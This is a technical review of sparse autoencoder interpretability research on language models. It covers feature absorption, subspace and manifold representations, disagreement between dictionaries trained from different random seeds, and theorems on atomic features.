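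Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, with 65,536 latents and a smallest nested part of 2,048. With 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Representing a first letter took one latent on average instead of three. The Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

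The smallest part of the dictionary has too few latents by design, which makes it vulnerable to hedging. In the earlier one-latent calculation, the best direction always leaned from the parent towards the child. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that the theoretical argument for Matryoshka training needs an extra assumption under which the first latent aligns with the parent. A lower absorption rate therefore does not prove that the general latent has the right direction.

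Other critics question how complete the remedy is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) finds that Matryoshka training reduces "hard" absorption, which affects whether a latent fires, but leaves "soft" absorption, which affects how strongly it fires. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

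Another remedy, OrtSAE, penalises similar dictionary directions. *C²R* (2026) argues that absorption concerns when latents fire, and penalises redundant activity instead. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that a matching pursuit autoencoder recovered an artificial hierarchy with correlations within and between levels, which neither BatchTopK nor Matryoshka could fully reconstruct. The paper adds that these earlier methods do not identify which latent is the parent of which.

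### Concepts that occupy a plane or a curve

A different problem arises when one concept needs several dimensions. Suppose its activations are spread evenly around a unit circle. The data then determine the plane but no pair of directions within it, as with equal eigenvalues in PCA. Independent component analysis cannot identify a pair either, because every rotation within the plane leaves the distribution unchanged.

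A sparse dictionary can use more than two directions to represent the circle. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point exactly with an average L1 penalty of 1.27. The penalty drops to 1.05 with eight evenly spaced latents and 1.01 with sixteen, and adding more always lowers it. With many latents, each covers a short arc and is nearly parallel to its neighbours. Researchers call such a set a *tiling*. Rotating all the latents together leaves the average penalty unchanged, so separate runs can learn different tilings. The data can determine where the latents should point only if the activations cluster at a few points, such as one for each weekday.

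Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this preference. For a feature of two or more dimensions, adding any other direction in the feature's subspace to a perpendicular basis lowers the average L1 loss. They assume that the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere, that the codes are optimal, and that the penalty is not too large.

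They also ask how many latents a tiling needs. Let a feature of strength t occupy q dimensions, and let at most k latents be active for it. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the number of latents N must satisfy

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((q − k)/k)

for some constant C. This is a *covering number*, the number of small pieces needed to cover the whole feature. With one active latent, whose coefficient may have either sign, a circle needs 16 directions for an error of 10 per cent and 158 for 1 per cent. A sphere in three dimensions needs at least 200 and 20,000. Once k reaches q, the exponent is zero and the bound no longer forces any splitting.

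Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions, added 5 per cent noise, and trained several autoencoders with 256 latents on each shape. ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders all assigned different latents to different parts of the shapes. But the TopK versions allowed four active latents, more than the two or three dimensions of any shape, so the covering bound did not require them to split. The L1 result does not apply to TopK either, so the theory does not explain why these autoencoders split the shapes.

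Another of their experiments suggests that TopK splits features mainly when it allows too few active latents. They counted how many latents accounted for 90 per cent of a feature's reconstruction. For a 16-dimensional feature, the count was 31.8 with 64 active latents but 646.8 with 32. For a four-dimensional feature, it stayed near 8 at both settings. Pairs of opposite latents along 16 and 4 axes would give counts of 32 and 8, so the autoencoder may have found a compact representation whenever it had enough active latents.

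### Learning subspaces instead of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder (SASA) replaces single latents with groups of r latents. The encoder computes r coefficients for each group, and the sparsifier keeps the s groups whose coefficient vectors are longest. A kept group may use all its coefficients, with either sign, so giving each part of a circle its own latent has no benefit. An additional penalty removes unneeded dimensions from each group.

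They prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, if r is large enough and the penalty is small enough, every best solution uses one group, and that group's directions span exactly the feature's subspace. Recovery is therefore at the level of the subspace: the map from activation to reconstruction is unique, but the directions inside the group are not. The theorem does not cover several features active at once.

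Experiments on layer 7 of GPT-2 compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders of the same total width, 24,576 directions. SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active, and the others had 120 active latents. The experiments tested first letters and ten concept families, such as weekdays, months and countries. They measured how often other latents took over from those that detect the family, and whether the selected latents revealed which member was present.

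| Measure on GPT-2 | Best of the other three | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Language model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Score of written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The family comparison favours SASA because it scores each group of six directions as one unit but scores the other autoencoders one latent at a time, so it misses any absorption inside a group. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores single latents in every method, although SASA received normalised activations and the other autoencoders did not. Reducing the groups from six directions to two raised mean family absorption to 43.4 per cent but mean first-letter absorption only from 11.3 to 13.9 per cent. Most of the first-letter improvement therefore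 does not depend on wide groups.

BatchTopK was the best of the other three on first letters, so Matryoshka training did not reproduce the large advantage that Bussmann and colleagues found. The two tests used different language models, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so Matryoshka's results on Gemma may not carry over to other settings.

### How existing autoencoders represent curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study *manifolds*, which here means curved, low-dimensional shapes in activation space. They distinguish three outcomes:

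- In *capture*, a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole shape and fires on every part of it.
- In *shattering*, different parts of the shape activate almost entirely different latents.
- In *dilution*, the active latents overlap from one part to the next, but no small group accounts for the whole.

They prove that a dictionary can capture the shape if it contains k directions that span the shape's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and the mutual coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k = 2, so every pair of directions in the dictionary must have an absolute cosine below 1/3. The guarantee is for an ideal sparse solver, not a trained encoder.

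In an artificial test, TopK autoencoders with 512 latents were trained on 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, placed in 128 dimensions. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about 4 latents could fire on each input. Allowing fewer shattered the shapes, and allowing more diluted them.

They then trained five types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each known shape, they added latents one by one, each time choosing the one that most improved reconstruction. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the shape occupied, which indicates dilution. For the shape representing calendar years, some latents fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. A latent's top examples might therefore suggest that it represents "years ending in 7" when it is one of many latents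 that jointly represent the year.

To find which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to the pattern of active and inactive latents:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if not, hᵢ accounts for how often it fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures its direct link with latent j. Jᵢⱼ is positive between latents that capture a shape together and strongly negative between latents that shatter it. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, with three latents for each, grouping latents by Jᵢⱼ gave the correct groups, as did grouping them by the probability that one fires given another, but grouping them by the cosine between their dictionary directions did not. Searching for nearly parallel latents can therefore miss a split concept.

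### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up the single dictionary and divide activation space into regions. Their method, a *mixture of factor analyzers*, describes an activation in region i as

x = μᵢ + Wᵢz + noise,

where μᵢ is the region's centre, the columns of Wᵢ are a few local directions, and z contains independent Gaussian coordinates. A curved concept can then stretch over several neighbouring regions, each of them roughly flat.

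The rotation problem remains inside each region, so Shafran and colleagues conclude that only the span of Wᵢ is meaningful. They still label individual columns as semantic or syntactic, but those labels could change if another run found a rotated set of columns.

Models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, were trained on activations from Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions covered a broad theme such as films, and others a single word such as "National". As the number of regions grew, most of Gemma's regions became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad. The number of regions influences how finely the method divides a concept, much as dictionary size does for an autoencoder. In steering tests, moving activations towards a region's centre usually worked better than using autoencoder latents, often scoring about twice as high.

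### Is a split concept a failure?

Chanin and colleagues accept some splits. One autoencoder has a latent for words that start with lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L". Both are easy to identify, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent. Bussmann and colleagues are more critical of splitting, because if latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace one for punctuation, the dictionary lacks a concept that the language model may use. Bhalla and colleagues argue that when a concept lies on a curve, different runs may cover it with latents in different but "equally valid" ways, which would explain some of the instability between runs.

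Two tilings can describe the same circle equally well. If many tilings are equally good, the data do not identify any of them, and neither the number of latents nor the boundaries between them reveals anything about the network. Their equal validity supports the reconstruction, but it does not justify naming the individual latents. There is better evidence for the plane itself. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the centre for one weekday to the centre for the next, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the subspace of one SASA group from Mistral-7B's activations, the probability of naming a month fell from 86 to 41 per cent. Removing other groups had little effect.

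Absorption is harder to defend as a finer description. A separate latent for "short" is reasonable, but the general latent then stands for "starts with S, apart from certain words", and the exceptions depend on which words happened to get their own latents. The switching-off experiment also shows that the model used the "starts with S" direction for "short", so the gap is in the autoencoder rather than the model. Monitoring for deception with such a latent could miss the cases for which the dictionary has a more specific latent.

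## Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random seed

Training the same autoencoder twice on the same activations, with only the random starting values changed, usually produces two different dictionaries. Estimates of how much they differ vary widely. In one study of Pythia-160M, fewer than half of the latents had a counterpart in the other run, while in another the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.82. Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted matches and chose their settings. Some real disagreement remains, concentrated in particular kinds of latents.

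### A strict count of shared latents

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By their strict criterion, which requires a cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder rows and dictionary directions, the runs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent.

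They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 42 per cent chance of having a counterpart in each other run, only about 1 per cent would remain unmatched after eight comparisons. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

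Latents that recurred in more runs had better explanation scores on average. But many that appeared in only one run also had good explanations, so a single dictionary misses interpretable latents that another run would have found.

Agreement across seeds fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or allowed more to be active, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at similar sparsity. Gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, also agreed more than TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, but not a complete list of the features a network uses. They attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the training loss. Their experiments do not test this explanation, because runs would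 also disagree if several dictionaries shared the same lowest loss.

### High average agreement with TopK

Later in 2025, Song and colleagues replied that high agreement is achievable and urged researchers to treat it as an essential test of an autoencoder. They compared seven types of autoencoder on the residual streams of two language models in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). The autoencoders had 16,384 latents for layer 8 of Pythia-160M and 65,536 for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, and were trained on 500 million tokens. For each type, they tried several settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, the average cosine after one-to-one matching. The table gives results for six of the types.

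| Autoencoder | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Agreement was higher for latents that fired more often. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia, the rarest matched latents, which fired at most about twice per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51. The most frequent ones averaged 0.96. Most latents fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens and averaged 0.84.

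Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to explain why TopK does well. The theorem requires the spark of the dictionary D to exceed 2k. Song and colleagues prove that this holds if encoding Dc returns exactly c for every code c with at most k non-zero entries.

However, a single-pass encoder cannot pass this test when k is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. The encoder can read one latent correctly at any strength of a second latent only if the first latent's encoder row is perpendicular to the second's dictionary direction. If this holds for every pair, the dictionary directions are linearly independent. Pythia's activation space has 768 dimensions, so it can hold at most 768 such directions, but the autoencoder had 16,384. The theorem can therefore apply only approximately, and Song and colleagues accept that high agreement on real activations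 is empirical evidence rather than a guarantee.

### Why the estimates differ

The two studies of Pythia-160M differ in several ways at once.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth feedforward layer | Residual stream at layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Measure | Share of latents that meet the strict criterion | Average cosine after matching |
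| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.82 |

Part of the gap comes from the difference in measures. A latent with a cosine of 0.65 can raise the average but counts as unshared under the strict criterion. The same is true of a latent whose dictionary direction recurs but whose encoder row does not. But Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries also seem to agree less on average than those of Song and colleagues. Their average cosine was 0.72 for latents that had the same counterpart by encoder row and by dictionary direction, and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average was below 0.72. These figures may include encoder rows, which Song and colleagues did not compare.

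Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, which tends to raise agreement, and deliberately chose the settings with the highest agreement. Their shorter training should have lowered agreement. Neither study varied all these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Choosing settings by agreement may also lead to the wrong sparsity level. For Pythia, the TopK setting with the highest agreement was k = 20, the lowest value that Song and colleagues tried. For layer 12 of Gemma it was k = 80, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the same layer needs 200 to 250 active latents. A k that is too low favours latents that mix correlated features, and every run may learn the same mixture.

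The results for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty are harder to reconcile. These autoencoders agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders in Paulo and Belrose's study, but had the lowest agreement of all types in Song and colleagues' study. Latents that rarely or never fire are a likely reason, since Song and colleagues found many of them in their ReLU dictionaries. A latent that never fires receives no training signal from the reconstruction error, so its direction stays near its random starting value and matches another run only by chance, which lowers the average agreement. This explanation fits the results, but neither group tested it by removing those latents and comparing the rest.

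### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent recurs across random seeds. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, and each on a billion activations from layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a latent had a match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is far higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues required matching latents to have similar dictionary directions but not similar encoder rows.

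The paper gives two sets of figures for the same setting. In these, 45 or 52 per cent of latents were stable, recurring in nearly every run, and 8 or 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in almost none. Comparing stable with unstable latents therefore leaves out about two fifths of the dictionary.

The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling and punctuation. A typical explanation for one was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable latents had explanations such as "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the explanations alone, with 88 per cent accuracy on a balanced test of 100 latents. Words share letters in many overlapping ways, so separate runs may group them differently.

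Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off random sets of latents to see how much each group mattered. They switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent) and usually more weakly. Even so, removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly. When they replaced GPT-2's activations with the resulting reconstructions, the model's next-word predictions also worsened much less without the unstable latents than without the stable ones. A researcher can therefore mostly ignore the unstable latents when using a dictionary to reconstruct activations, but not when interpreting or monitoring a particular latent, because a rare concept may matter even if it contributes little to average error.

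Longer training did not remove the instability. As the researchers increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8 per cent, while the stable share continued to grow slowly. Short training is therefore an unlikely cause, but runs from different seeds could still end in different local minima.

The share of unstable latents also varied between layers and models. With 16,384 latents, it fell from 22 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3 per cent at layer 10, and was at most 4 per cent in the three layers of Gemma-2 2B tested. The highest share was 47 per cent, in a dictionary of 65,536 latents for layer 7 of Pythia-160M. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable group shrank sharply.

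### Stability of different autoencoder types

Gerasimov and colleagues compared autoencoder types on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK, one of the types in the table, trains a single dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
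| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, ReLU with L1 has almost no unstable latents but explains 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off also depends on the number of active latents. ReLU with 91 active latents explains about as much variance as TopK with 32, yet has far fewer unstable latents. JumpReLU with 93 active latents matches the explained variance of TopK with 80, with a third of the share of unstable latents. Switching from TopK to ReLU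 or JumpReLU can therefore improve stability without worsening reconstruction if more active latents per input are acceptable.

Within TopK, by contrast, allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but makes the dictionary less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit leaves fewer equivalent solutions. As with the choice of k = 20 for Pythia, the greater stability under a tighter limit does not show that the latents are correct.

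An L1 penalty may produce stable latents because it distinguishes between directions that reconstruct the data equally well. However, the directions it selects can be wrong even if they are unique.

### Unstable latents share a region

Individual unstable latents differ between runs, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that they lie in roughly the same part of activation space each time. They measured the latents' spread using *effective rank*, which counts the dimensions a set of directions occupies and gives less weight to those it barely uses. Unstable latents had an effective rank of about 450 to 500 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents.

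The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the latents' dictionary directions to predict which latents were unstable. On a different run, it reached an F1 score of 0.67 to 0.73, depending on the cutoff for instability, which was about as good as on the run it was trained on. Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. A latent's direction therefore helps predict whether it will recur, which would be impossible if unstable latents were random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that separate runs often divide the same region into different latents.

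They used artificial data, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in one plane, to test whether this mechanism could produce instability. Only the latents for the plane were unstable, with a reappearance probability of about 0.25. These latents also matched the true directions poorly, while the latents for the general features matched closely.

The result resembles PCA with two equal eigenvalues, except that the artificial activations contain information about directions inside the plane, while a covariance matrix with equal eigenvalues does not. If each activation combines eight different features, chosen with equal probability, about a third of activations contain exactly one feature from the plane. Subtracting the general features from such an activation leaves that feature's direction.

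Gerasimov and colleagues used this idea to recover some of the missing directions from the activations. They selected activations with a single active unstable latent, subtracted what the other latents contributed, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true directions in the plane much better than the original latents did. But fixing these centres in the dictionary and retraining the encoder did not improve explained variance. In that respect the autoencoder's objective does resemble PCA with equal eigenvalues.

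Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain a reappearance probability of 0.25. Two latents match if the angle between them is at most about 46 degrees. If 20 directions in a plane are chosen at random, the chance that none lies that close to a given direction in the plane is only 0.3 per cent. So if each run had placed all 20 latents in the plane, nearly all of them would have counted as stable. Many of the unstable latents probably point partly out of the plane, for instance because they mix in general features.

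The mechanism is therefore an incomplete explanation even for data designed to demonstrate it. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that ambiguity within a shared subspace can produce unstable latents in real networks, though it need not cause all of them.

### Remedies

Starting both runs from the same seed makes the two dictionaries agree, but only by convention, because a different seed would have produced another dictionary that might be just as good. A different remedy for seed dependence could help training find the true directions, but only a comparison with known features can show that it does.

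Wang and colleagues train latents in a fixed order of importance. On their artificial data, this brought the dictionary much closer to the true directions. Agreement between runs improved less, from 0.57 to 0.66. In a second artificial test, based on the experiments of Song and colleagues, ordering made the sequence of latents more reproducible, but agreement between directions was about the same as for other autoencoders, and the reconstruction error was higher.

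The theorem behind ordered training assumes that the dictionary is unique apart from order, sign and scale, so the order is a convention and does not change the directions. The theorem also requires the true dictionary to minimise the ordered loss, which is doubtful when features occur together. The ordered loss includes the error of reconstructing each activation from the first latent alone, and this error falls if the latent's direction shifts towards those of features that often occur with its own, as in hedging.

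On layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, the ordered autoencoder's latents agreed less across seeds on average than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, and its reconstruction was slightly worse. Only about the first thousand latents agreed more closely. The ordered autoencoder may still suit an analyst who needs just the most important latents.

*Archetypal* autoencoders, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for image models, tie dictionary directions to representative points derived from the training data. This makes runs more similar by narrowing the choice of directions. But Gerasimov and colleagues could not get the method to reconstruct text activations competitively. The constraint helps recover the true features only if the representative points lie near individual feature directions. Most language-model activations contain many features at once, so a representative point may be a mixture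 of features even if it is reproducible.

Jedryszek and Crook propose weight regularisation, which discourages large weights. The usual penalty, the sum of squared weights, can discourage superfluous encoder components and so remove some differences between runs. But it cannot determine directions within a subspace, because rotating a set of latents together with their encoder rows leaves the sum of squares unchanged. If the network's features lie in a plane and the rest of the loss is the same for these rotations, adding the penalty will not favour any of them.

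*Whitening* changes how the loss measures error. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a closely related method that replaces the squared error with

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r,

where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. At α = 0 this is the ordinary squared error. Larger values of α give more weight to errors along directions in which activations vary little. Increasing α made TopK dictionaries more stable but substantially lowered explained variance. Some loss is inevitable, because explained variance still uses the ordinary squared error, which the autoencoder no longer minimises.

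Whitening helps independent component analysis by making the feature directions perpendicular, but features in superposition cannot all be perpendicular because they outnumber the dimensions. The test on GPT-2 measured only stability and reconstruction, so it does not show whether the latents came closer to the network's features.

Pooling latents from different runs avoids most of these losses in reconstruction, but requires training several autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs and dropped any whose cosine similarity with one they had already kept was 0.7 or more. They then built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often and trained it on only about 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary TopK dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. A dictionary built from the latents that recurred least often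 did worse than a randomly initialized one trained on the same number of tokens.

On standard benchmarks, the pooled dictionary was slightly better at detecting labelled concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656), and its explanations scored higher (0.850 against 0.818). It was slightly worse on two tests that remove selected latents to change a classifier's output. These results make it a practical choice when there is enough compute for several training runs.

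Pooling selects latents because they recur across runs, so some of the increase in stability comes from the selection itself. If two features always fire together and every run merges them, the pooled dictionary will contain the merged latent too. Pooling can also discard a correct latent for a rare feature that most runs miss. Even the brief training after pooling made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that directions other runs do not share can still help reconstruction. The researchers report pooling only for GPT-2, whose true directions are unknown, so the result cannot be checked against them.

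## Changing the dictionary size or the training data

If latents match features that a network really uses, a larger dictionary should keep the latents of a smaller one and add more, and a dictionary trained on different texts should contain many of the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no dictionary size gives the network's basic units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that such units exist and that larger dictionaries recover more of them if enough latents can be active at once.

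### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they do not divide into smaller ones. They tested completeness on layer 8 of GPT-2 with eight autoencoders that had between 768 and 98,304 latents. In *stitching*, they added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is *novel*, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If the error rises, the latent is a *reconstruction latent*, because the smaller dictionary already represents its information and the stitched dictionary counts it twice.

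Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sorted the larger dictionary's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one. Adding latents that scored below 0.7 (0.4 for two dictionaries on Gemma-2 2B) mostly reduced the error. The researchers linked each remaining latent to its counterparts above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. Adding the latents below the threshold and swapping the groups gradually turns the smaller dictionary into the larger one.

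In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary is only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10 per cent, roughly half of the difference in error between the two dictionaries. Much of the smaller dictionary's error therefore comes from missing information rather than from latents that are too coarse.

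This shows that the small dictionary is incomplete, but 768 latents may be too few to hold every canonical unit. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart above 0.7. This is higher than most results for different seeds, perhaps because these autoencoders used a sparsity penalty instead of a TopK limit, and because several latents could share one counterpart.

### Taking latents apart

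Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that the larger dictionaries were combining concepts. Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate why a dictionary might do this. Six latents can represent the colours and shapes separately, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations once the dictionary has room for them.

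To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a *meta-autoencoder*, which learns from the dictionary directions of another autoencoder. It reconstructed the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary from 2,304 meta-latents, using an average of four per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

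The meta-autoencoder explained 55 per cent of the variance of the directions. Four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 per cent of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents share components. The breakdowns were also interpretable enough that GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time. The meta-latents resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of similar size, and replacing them with their nearest counterparts from that dictionary made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

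These results show that many latents in large dictionaries share parts with others, but they don't show that the network lacks a separate feature for Einstein. The unexplained 45 per cent of the variance could include directions specific to single latents. Absorption, which adds a general feature's direction to a specific latent, would produce the same pattern. Related features could also have overlapping directions in the network itself.

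Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist and note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

### The atomic postulate

Peng and colleagues start from the linear formula x = Az and ask what would follow if it held exactly. Their postulate is that it does, with M unit-length columns in A and at most K non-zero entries in z, none of them negative. They call the columns *atomic directions*, and K the *description length*. Any dictionary B with at most k active directions must also satisfy the *lower restricted isometry property*,

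‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries,

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is the lower half of the restricted isometry property, and it is enough to make codes with at most k non-zero entries unique.

The theory also assumes that the features combine freely. The features are *rich* if, for every set of K features, their values on the inputs where no other features are active do not fit into finitely many subspaces of fewer than K dimensions. Every set of K features must therefore occur together, with strengths that vary independently enough to span the whole K-dimensional space.

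No real network strictly meets this condition. If K is at least 2, each combination must occur on infinitely many inputs, because any finite set of points fits on finitely many lines. A network that accepts texts of limited length has only finitely many inputs. Hierarchies violate the condition more seriously, because some combinations never occur at all. For example, if "jazz" never occurs without "music", no input contains "jazz" and K − 1 features other than "music".

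### Theorem 1: efficient exact dictionaries

The classical uniqueness theorems compare the true dictionary with others of the same size and sparsity level. Peng and colleagues allow both to vary. They call a dictionary with m directions and description length k *efficient* if at least one of these holds:

- It has the same size and description length as the true one (m = M and k = K).
- It has a shorter description length (k < K), whatever its size.
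- It is smaller and has less than twice the description length (m < M and k < 2K).

By Theorem 1, if the features are rich, an efficient dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must be the true one, apart from the order of its directions. Therefore, no exact dictionary can have a shorter description length than the true one, and an exact dictionary smaller than the true one must have a description length at least twice as long.

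For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, and only one is active at a time, so M = 3 and K = 1. The first two directions alone can reconstruct every activation, but activations along the third feature then need two active directions. Shrinking the dictionary from three directions to two doubles its description length.

The proof expresses each true direction in terms of the competing ones. Any set of 2K or fewer true directions is linearly independent, so their expressions together involve at least as many competing directions as there are true directions in the set. Any K true directions can be active at once, so their expressions together involve at most k competing directions. Peng and colleagues prove from these two facts that, if k is less than 2K, every true direction can be paired with a different competing direction, so the competing dictionary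 is at least as large as the true one.

The nine colour–shape combinations cut the description length from two to one without contradicting the theorem. They reconstruct the data exactly only if the relative strength of each colour and shape is fixed, which violates the richness condition. If the strengths vary independently, blue squares fill part of a plane, and one direction cannot reconstruct them exactly. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how freely feature strengths vary.

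The theorem also does not cover dictionaries that are larger than the true one and have the same description length. Description length is a maximum over all inputs, whereas an L1 penalty or BatchTopK limits an average. Training may therefore still favour an extra latent for a common pair of features.

### Theorem 2: the most prevalent features come first

Real dictionaries are probably smaller than the true one and never reconstruct activations exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a *recovery principle* for dictionaries that are too small. They assume that exactly K features are active on each input, that their strengths are spread over the full range from 0 to 1, and that whenever one feature is active, any other has at least a fixed probability of being inactive. This last condition excludes features that always occur together.

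Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most prevalent. Suppose that a dictionary of size m has the correct description length, satisfies the isometry condition, and has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Theorem 2 states that the dictionary recovers every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the feature's direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers a longer and longer list of features, starting with the most prevalent.

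Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing words under a limit on vocabulary. A single word for "tree by a sidewalk" saves space if the two usually appear together, but it cannot describe a tree on its own. The proof makes this precise by showing that if the dictionary accurately reconstructs activations in which a given set of features is active, some set of K latents must span almost the same subspace as those features. Intersecting such subspaces then isolates single features, as in the classical proofs.

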